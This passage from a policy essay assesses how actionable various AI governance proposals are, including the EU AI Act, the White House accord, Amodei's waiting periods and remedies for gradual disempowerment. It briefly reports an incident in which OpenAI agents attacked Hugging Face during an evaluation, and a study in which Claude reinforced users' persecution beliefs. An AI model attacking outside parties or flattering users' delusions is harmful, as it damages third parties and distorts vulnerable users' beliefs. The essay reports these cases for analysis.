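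A developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This partly answers Hacker and colleagues' complaint that the Act considers only the most powerful models. A modest model that every employer uses to screen applicants still fits the Act poorly, because systemic risk has to be specific to advanced capabilities.

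Developers of designated models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

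The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly about misuse, and the last is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents. The required risks therefore fall largely within the two categories that they considered too narrow.

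The first draft, from November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The final code mentions concentration of power and risks to economic security and democratic processes as examples of other possible systemic risks, but each company judges whether its own model poses them.

The narrower list is defensible because a developer can test whether its model helps someone make a weapon, but can't test how much power its whole industry will have over a government. Requiring developers to try might produce long reports that nobody could check. But the code doesn't assign this work to anyone else, so risks that involve many companies could go without a proper assessment.

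It is too early to say much about the law's effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Several signatories already had similar frameworks, so their compliance doesn't show that the law changed their behaviour. The law's main effect may be to keep companies from abandoning risk assessments, since the EU would still require one from a company that dropped its own.

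### Human control of nuclear weapons

In a 2018 RAND report on AI and nuclear war, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn described the danger that AI capable of finding hidden missiles would create pressure to strike first, an example Zwetsloot and Dafoe later used. Leaders under time pressure might also rely too heavily on machines for warnings and advice. A promise of human control mainly addresses the danger of handing decisions to machines, and does not make submarines harder to find.

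The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

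US law followed a month later, but only as a statement of policy. In the annual defence act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it as a separate law.

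The promise required little of either government, because each has its own reasons to keep control of its arsenal, whatever the other does. Compliance is also almost impossible to check, since neither will let the other inspect its command systems. The promise does not define human control, either. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning formally makes the decision, but may have little basis for disagreeing with the system. Neither country had announced plans to automate launches, so the statement produced no visible change in behaviour.

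Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi apparently reached an agreement covering far more decisions than the 2024 statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who worries that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must remain human.

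Congress could set such limits for US forces. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills in the armed forces, but neither had passed. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recommends similar safeguards in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

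### Layoffs that employers don't attribute to AI

Governments need to know how quickly AI is replacing workers before they can respond well. New York tried to find out by adding a question to its existing layoff notice form. Private employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state must usually give the labour department 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoff and, if so, which technology was involved.

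By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and press reports found that none had ticked the box. Over roughly the same period, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 that employers publicly attributed to AI. The figures cover different places and layoffs, so they don't prove that anyone in New York answered falsely, but they make the unticked boxes less credible.

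Suppose 16 of the 160 companies had replaced workers with AI. If each had a 10% chance of admitting it, the probability that none would is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. If each had a 50% chance, the probability would be about 1 in 65,000. The result could therefore mean that such layoffs were rare or that employers rarely reported them.

Employers have reasons to leave the box empty. Blaming AI may bring bad publicity, and most layoffs have more than one cause. For example, a company may cut staff to pay for AI investments without using AI to do their work. The department also has no easy way to check the answer. A company that stops hiring young workers because AI can do their tasks has no layoff to report.

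New York's measure kept its structural purpose, because the state wanted to add up many separate decisions to see a trend. But it relied on each company's account of its own motives. A better form might ask for facts that an inspector could check, such as how many people did a task before and after the company automated it. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed quarterly reports on AI-related job losses. These would cover more employers, but would have the same problem if they depended on employers to name the cause.

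### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the *windfall clause* in 2020. An AI company would legally commit to giving away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The purpose was to get companies to agree to share the gains from AI before anyone knew which company would win them. The clause might also weaken the race between companies a little, since winning would be worth less.

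One illustrative schedule in the proposal works like income tax. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would give 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion.

The boards of the leading AI companies would have had to sign, and none of these companies is publicly known to have done so. The promise costs a company very little while such profits are unlikely, but the company also gains little from making it early. As the profits become more plausible, its investors have more to lose. One company's signature is also worth little to the public unless that company earns the profits.

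OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but the non-profit's share of profits no longer rises automatically when profits become extreme.

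Going public may make it harder for AI companies to make new promises to share their profits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its new shareholders bought a claim on its future profits, so they would probably object to giving much of them away unless a law required every competitor to do the same.

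### Taxes on robots and AI use

The European Parliament debated a robot tax in 2017, after the rapporteur Mady Delvaux suggested that governments might need one if automation reduced their income from taxing workers. Parliament left the idea out of its final resolution. The same year, Bill Gates supported a robot tax, and South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called the South Korean change the world's first robot tax, although it introduced no new tax.

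More recent proposals tax AI use instead of machines. In May 2025, Amodei suggested a version of a token tax, in which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government. Measuring revenue is easier than defining a robot, but a 3% rate would replace little of the tax that workers pay now.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and brings in $15,000 in taxes. If her employer replaces her with an AI service that costs $20,000 a year, a 3% tax on the service raises only $600. The rate would have to be 75% to replace the lost revenue. Taxes on the employer's higher profits would reduce the shortfall, but not the state's new dependence on companies for revenue.

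National legislatures could adopt such taxes, but companies may then move their investment elsewhere, and economists disagree about whether the taxes would help. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, for example, found in 2022 that taxing robots made sense in their model only while workers who couldn't easily retrain were still in the workforce. Legislatures also lack clear evidence of displacement, and nobody is ticking the forms that could provide it.

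Narrowing the gap between US taxes on labour and on capital would be less ambitious and might be easier to pass. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US tax system taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A smaller gap would make automation less attractive where it saves firms more in tax than in labour, and legislators wouldn't have to define a robot.

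### The liability directive the EU withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the output and that the output had caused the damage.

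This would have addressed an obstacle, because an applicant wrongly rejected by faulty screening software can rarely find out why. A greater chance of paying damages would also have made carelessness more expensive for every company in the EU market.

The European Parliament and member state governments had to agree on the text of the directive. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had opposed the directive, several governments thought it duplicated other rules, and the Commission had turned towards reducing regulation to help European companies compete. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, objected to the withdrawal.

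Part of the idea survived in another law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault and lets courts order disclosure and presume causation in difficult cases. But it compensates people only for injury, damage to property or lost data, so the rejected job applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

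### Proposals to slow the race

Calls to slow AI development became much more prominent in 2026. Some came from inside the companies, including an employee letter in July. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

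Both worries are mainly about loss of control, but his remedy was structural. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

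The evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. They could also make the other two steps easier to verify. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord applies similar expectations to several competitors at once, as a structural remedy should. But it is voluntary, so a company under pressure can stop complying without breaking the law.

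Amodei asked for binding rules in a second essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for a law that would apply only to the most advanced developers. These developers would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to mandatory tests, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could block models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds.

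The waiting period is the most specific attempt to slow the race. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work. The effect of the wait depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with its older AI, or 120 days with its newest one. If it has to wait *w* days before using the newest one, it completes *w*/180 of the work during the wait. The rest takes 120 × (1 − *w*/180) days, so the total is 120 + *w*/3 days.

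| Waiting period | Time to build the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 120 days |
| 14 days | About 125 days |
| 60 days | 140 days |
| 90 days | 150 days |

In this invented example, even the longest wait leaves the developer 30 days faster than it would be without the new model. The wait would still give people time to study the model before relying on it, which Amodei also wants.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and in February the company had already weakened its pledge to pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

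It is hard to tell whether any of this has slowed the company down. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate came before the essay, so it can't measure the delay's effect, but it shows how fast progress was before the company tried to slow it. Competitors have not waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

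### Whether competition can reward caution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's caution spreads to others without a law. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

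In the two-developer game, this would raise the payoff from being careful. Caution becomes the better choice if the better staff and customers it attracts are worth more than the 1 unit a developer gains by going fast. This could plausibly work for practices that are visible and require relatively few resources, such as publishing a safety report. It seems less likely to work for a long delay, when a company might lose revenue and staff to faster rivals. Amodei admits that the approach works better for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

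### Critics on both sides

Some critics think Amodei's proposals give the state and large companies too much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but not controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also thinks leading companies would write the rules to keep others out. Limiting the law to the most advanced developers reduces the burden on small companies, but the largest companies could still shape the rules because they have the most expertise and money to influence an agency.

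Others think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The calculation above gives this some support. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so official tests could give companies a stamp of approval while they continue to take serious risks. This objection is stronger against the tests than against the waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

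The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the audits and risk reports would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own policy, which suggests that companies can produce one document for the regulator and another for their own use. He also thinks companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

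Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Common Dreams also quotes, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says its lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei asks in his essay for federal rules that states can exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A fairly easy test of Bullock's prediction would be to introduce a bill with the essay's five principles and see whether Anthropic lobbies for it.

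### A ban and a dialogue

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also make international agreements against superintelligence an aim of US policy.

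The bill specifies who must do what, and it applies to all American developers at once, but its definition of superintelligence needs work. The sponsors' summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system could meet the first description long before it met the second, so companies and courts would need to know which applied.

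The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The midterm elections improved those odds a little. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. Frudd reports that Trump is open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

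Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Sanders and Casar's international provision is meant to address this risk, but their domestic pause would begin whether or not China agreed. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, WPXI reports. That lead leaves room for a delay of a few weeks but much less for an indefinite pause.

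The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could prevent one kind of structural disaster, in which a government mistakes another country's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it does nothing to slow AI development.

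Before the November summit, observers were still asking what counted as an incident and who would be at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but Bessent insisted the United States must stay ahead in the race. Both governments may sincerely want to avoid accidents while continuing to compete.

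### How the proposals compare

The table codes each proposal on the six criteria for tractability. For reversibility, "yes" means that officials can correct mistakes or, where others have to rely on an actor's promise, that the actor can't easily drop it.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Decision-maker | Authority and capacity | Checkable action | Bearable cost | Benefit alone | Suitable reversibility |
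|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | In force | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear use | US–China statement and US policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| New York layoff question | Adopted | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Windfall clause | Stalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Robot or token tax | Stalled | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
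| EU liability directive | Withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Proposed; 14-day trial at Anthropic | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed, details unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

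These are judgement calls, made with knowledge of what happened to each proposal, and another assessor could reasonably change several of them. Even so, the criteria clearly don't predict adoption. The liability directive does best on them, but it failed because too few governments wanted it. The six criteria cover whether somebody could act and what it would cost, but a theory of change must also include a reason for them to act.

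The three adopted measures required little that the actors weren't already doing. The EU required tests that several developers already ran, the nuclear powers kept control that they had announced no plans to give up, and New York's employers had to consider one more checkbox. This probably made adoption easier, but it also limits how much difference the measures can make.

When proposals became measures, their focus also tended to shift from relationships between actors to duties that one actor can carry out, such as a developer testing its own model or a government keeping a person in its own chain of command. Such duties can still be a structural remedy if they change what all the competitors gain by taking risks. The EU's duties do this for testing, because they apply to every developer of a sufficiently capable model in its market. They do much less about the pace of development or the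 concentration of power, since a company can test each model carefully and still release the next one as quickly as its rivals.

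## How actionable the proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment are

Gradual disempowerment is hard to break into tasks that one actor can do alone, because it would come from millions of separate decisions to rely on AI instead of people. Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of remedies: measuring the loss of human influence, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, strengthening people's own influence, and aligning whole social systems with human interests. They think a robust response needs progress in all four.

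### Measuring the loss of influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people still create. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can understand it.

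A national statistics office could collect some of this data. It already surveys companies about their spending, so it could also ask how much of that spending no person approved. AI's share of GDP is harder to measure, because if an accountant does twice as much work with AI, someone has to decide how much of the extra output to credit to the accountant and how much to the AI. The complexity of legislation seems a poor indicator, since most citizens couldn't follow a tax code long before AI.

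The proposals lack a plan for acting on the figures. Kulveit and colleagues ask at what point the loss of influence becomes critical, but nobody knows, so there is not yet a threshold that would require action. In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, published a list of research projects for others to take up. He wanted more indicators, with policies tied to them, and guessed that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. His estimate suggests that the projects are easy to start, and also that little work had been done on them.

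Some of the best data so far concern individual chatbot users. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two Anthropic researchers worked on it with Douglas and David Duvenaud, another co-author of the original paper. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

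| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that it had actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that users had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
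| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some users later regretted it.

The 0.076% rate of severe conversations could be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated 3% of those as severe, that would add 0.03 percentage points to the severe rate, a large part of the total. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

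Anthropic could use these numbers to decide how to weight user ratings in training. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. A model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. A company that trains on quick ratings may therefore be rewarding the behaviour it wants to prevent. It could give less weight to ratings from conversations about relationships or health, and check whether the 8% falls. However, this remedy gives a company no reason to accept lower ratings if its rivals don't.

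The study is less useful for gradual disempowerment. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count for someone who has GPS. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose staff forget how to assess a claim could do well on this measure, even though the agency would no longer need them. The researchers do connect their work to gradual disempowerment by suggesting that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects nobody's values. Their data don't test this.

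### Limits that become more tempting to evade

The second group contains the most familiar policies. Legislatures could require human oversight of critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets or trading in some markets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. Kulveit and colleagues also hope for cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. For the legal measures, it is fairly clear who would act and what they would do, and an inspector could use how often reviewers overrule AI as an indicator.

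Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each limit means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more companies gain by getting around the limit. Suppose a company could save $1 million a year by skipping a required human review, but the expected fine is $2 million, so it complies. If better AI raises the saving to $5 million, the company gains by breaking the rule, even though the law and its enforcement have not changed.

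A legislature could partly fix this by making the fine grow with the saving, or with revenue, as fines under the EU AI Act do. But a country that did this would still face competition from others. If some countries give up growth to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. An international agreement to prevent this is still missing.

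Douglas was also pessimistic about the long term, where he thought red tape against gradual disempowerment was basically doomed, but he considered it crucial in the short term. These views are compatible, because a limit that holds for ten years gives people that long to find something better. The limit's value then depends on whether the remaining two groups produce anything.

A ban on AI systems owning assets may be the easiest limit to adopt, because they own practically nothing today and few people would lose anything. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. These laws keep AI systems from owning assets directly, but a person could still hold assets in their own name and do whatever an AI system advised.

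### Giving people better tools and representatives

For the third group, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They also propose *AI delegates*, which would argue for a person's interests and keep up with competitors that use AI. They warn that simply giving voters more direct control might not help, because AI could also change the culture that influences what voters want. Most of these proposals are aims that don't yet specify who should do what.

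*The Intelligence Curse*, an April 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, comes closer to naming both. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. They propose using technology to prevent AI catastrophes, spreading AI that makes individuals more capable, and strengthening democratic institutions. Entrepreneurs and engineers can do much of this work by building tools, without waiting for a law. They could also check whether people who use the tools keep their bargaining power. The proposal's weak point is that employers may still choose to replace these people once AI works better without them.

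Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out different priorities in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post he spent only about an hour and a half on. He doubts that all humans would lose power this way, but he thinks a small group could gain far too much. He makes three proposals.

The first is *mandatory interoperability*. AI companies would have to let other firms customise their models deeply, including by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. Either outside inspectors would check that the companies provide this access, or the companies would give their models to secure third parties that provide it. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve users' interests better, while the original developers still earned money from the underlying models. Greenblatt compares this to rules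 that separate the owner of a telephone network from the companies that sell services on it. He would keep restrictions on uses such as making biological weapons, but wouldn't let developers control other uses through their terms of service.

This proposal has an actor (a legislature) and a checkable action, and progress could be measured by how many people use a version that the original developer doesn't control. One commenter doubted that it would have much effect, because customising a public model wouldn't remove the developer's profits or give anyone access to the stronger models the developer keeps private. Another replied that competition between customised versions could at least lower prices. Giving more organisations copies of a powerful model would probably also create more opportunities for theft.

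Greenblatt's second proposal is an AI representative for every person, aligned to that person and competitive with other AI. It could invest their savings, warn them if a company was escaping its shareholders' control, and point out choices they might regret. He believes this would mostly solve the problem if people got these representatives while they still had power.

The third is public awareness, through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent releases. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between people's representatives and the models that companies use internally. Amodei's waiting period might also narrow this gap, by delaying a developer's use of a new model for research.

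Greenblatt ranks several popular remedies lower:

- *Tools that make people more productive.* Companies already have huge incentives to build these, and better tools may speed up AI progress too, so people might not stay useful for much longer.
- *Brain–computer interfaces and emulated minds.* He thinks these might help against misaligned AI, but representatives would do more about this particular problem.
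- *Open-source and local AI.* It would be hard to keep these competitive, and forcing companies to publish very capable models could be dangerous.
- *AI for contracts, coordination and faster government.* He would welcome this but sees no easy way to advance it now.
- *Redistribution and defending democracy.* He supports both but expects extra work on them to achieve less at present.
- *Research on aligning civilisation.* This is hard, and people's AI advisers could do it later.

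Laine welcomed the first two proposals in a comment but defended the productivity tools, arguing that if people gain power before the fastest changes begin, they will be in a better position when those changes arrive. He also thinks the direction of technology depends heavily on particular people's choices, while another commenter thought commercial pressure towards full automation was a much stronger influence. The dispute is partly about speed, since Laine accepts that the tools matter less if AI progress is very fast.

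### Would everyone cooperate better if everyone were smarter?

The longest objection in the comments is that representatives would arrive either too early or too late. While AI is still weak enough for human skill to matter, governments and large companies have the best lawyers and strategists, so they gain more from it than ordinary people do. Once AI is good enough to offset that advantage, it can also replace ordinary people, who then have nothing left to bargain with. The critic also expects governments to capture the system, for example by insisting that every representative put the law first and then rewriting the law.

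This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the powerful are a single group. Another commenter pointed out that even politicians in office need support from rival factions, some of which would defend the system. Weak AI could also do more for people who still have votes and jobs than the objection implies. For example, an AI representative could help someone appeal against a benefits decision without being better than a government department at everything.

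A different objection is that states and companies might have representatives too. If an old model represents a citizen while the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a better one, the citizen's representative may adopt the government's view. Jan Kulveit made a similar case in his June 2025 post *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that people are only some of the agents that pursue goals, so giving every agent AI needn't improve people's relative position.

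Duvenaud thinks the empirical crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed. They might also race to make binding threats first, or reject a complicated deal because the weaker states feared losing power under it later. Duvenaud isn't certain which would happen.

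Smarter representatives might not be enough, since they would still recommend going fast in the two-developer game. The representatives have to change the game, for instance by agreeing on inspections and penalties that people found too difficult to negotiate. They can do this only if each side can verify what the other has agreed to.

Researchers could investigate part of this now. Douglas's list includes simulating hundreds of interacting AI agents to see how well groups escape stable but bad outcomes. If stronger models reached and kept agreements more often, that would give some support to Greenblatt's plan, but it wouldn't settle the question, because simulated agents have no army or shareholders behind them.

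A legislature could start with a more limited version of the plan by requiring AI assistants to put their users' interests first, much as lawyers must put their clients' interests first. Testers could check whether an assistant recommends its maker's products when a rival's are better. The findings of *Who's in Charge?* suggest that such a law should not define users' interests by thumbs-up ratings alone.

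### Aligning a whole society

The fourth group of remedies is research on what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to keep human values and agency in systems made up of many people, institutions and AI models. They call for this research because, they say, nobody has a compelling vision of how very capable AI could be part of society while people keep meaningful influence. Researchers and funders would need to start the work, but they have no agreed indicator of progress because they haven't settled what success would be.

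To make the goal more specific, Douglas asked what the world would have to look like in two or three years for people to think things were going well, and which good futures are also feasible. He also wanted a theory of how groups and their members influence each other's values. He guessed that people would have to wait for early, aligned AGI to solve this, but thought it couldn't hurt to try beforehand. That is reasonable for a theory, but a government can't wait for one before deciding how much of its work to delegate.

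More concrete work on causes might help in the meantime. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how a hazard leads to harm for six risks, including gradual loss of control, so that people can look for an intervention at each step. Chin complains that discussions of catastrophic AI risk often lack such step-by-step accounts. For risks with feedback loops, the paper recommends STPA, the safety-engineering method that identifies who controls what.

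Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further and proposes a design for institutions. Legislatures would set aside a budget for bodies that prevent long-term problems. Politicians couldn't divert this money in a crisis and could change the budget only with a supermajority. Some important decisions would require human deliberation even if AI could make them faster, because people lose skills they don't use. The design also includes separate forums for debating values, and barriers to stop people from using economic power to gain political power.

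Sahoo tested these ideas in a mathematical model. Human capacity to challenge AI's decisions, *C*, changes each year according to this equation:

next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*)

*D* is the share of decisions that institutions hand to AI, from 0 to 1, and *u* is 1 if people's capacity goes unused and 0 if they use it. Without any remedy, recovery in the model becomes infeasible after about 18 years. Ordinary remedies, such as formal ways to challenge AI's decisions, extend this to about 25 years, and protected budgets extend it to about 38. With the full design, recovery stays feasible for even longer, and human capacity starts to recover.

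The dates depend heavily on the two assumed rates of decay. Suppose institutions delegate everything from the first year, people never practise, and recovery becomes infeasible once capacity falls to 20% of its original level. With Sahoo's main rates, capacity falls by 17% a year and reaches that level in about nine years. With his lowest rates, it falls by 5% a year and takes about 31 years. In his own tests, changing the rates put the point of no return between 8 and 50 years away. That range is wider than the difference between no remedy and protected budgets.

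The sources don't establish the rates either. Sahoo supports the 9% annual loss from disuse with research in which people lost 5–15% of their skill per month, and converts this to roughly 8–12% a year. But a loss of 5% a month compounds to about 46% a year. A case study meant to support the model gives spending on prevention in 2007, before it fell, as $150 billion, or 86% of US federal spending. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the share would be roughly 5%.

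Nothing in Sahoo's equation can increase *C*, so capacity keeps falling as long as institutions delegate anything. This is why the endpoint stays the same whatever the rates, a result he emphasises. The equation also can't produce the recovery he reports for his full design, so that result must depend on some further assumption.

If training instead restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at 0.05 ÷ (0.17 + 0.05), or about 23%, even with full delegation and no practice. That is just above the assumed point of no return. If training restored 10%, capacity would settle at about 37%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that ordinary remedies 'only delay the end' because the model leaves out recovery.

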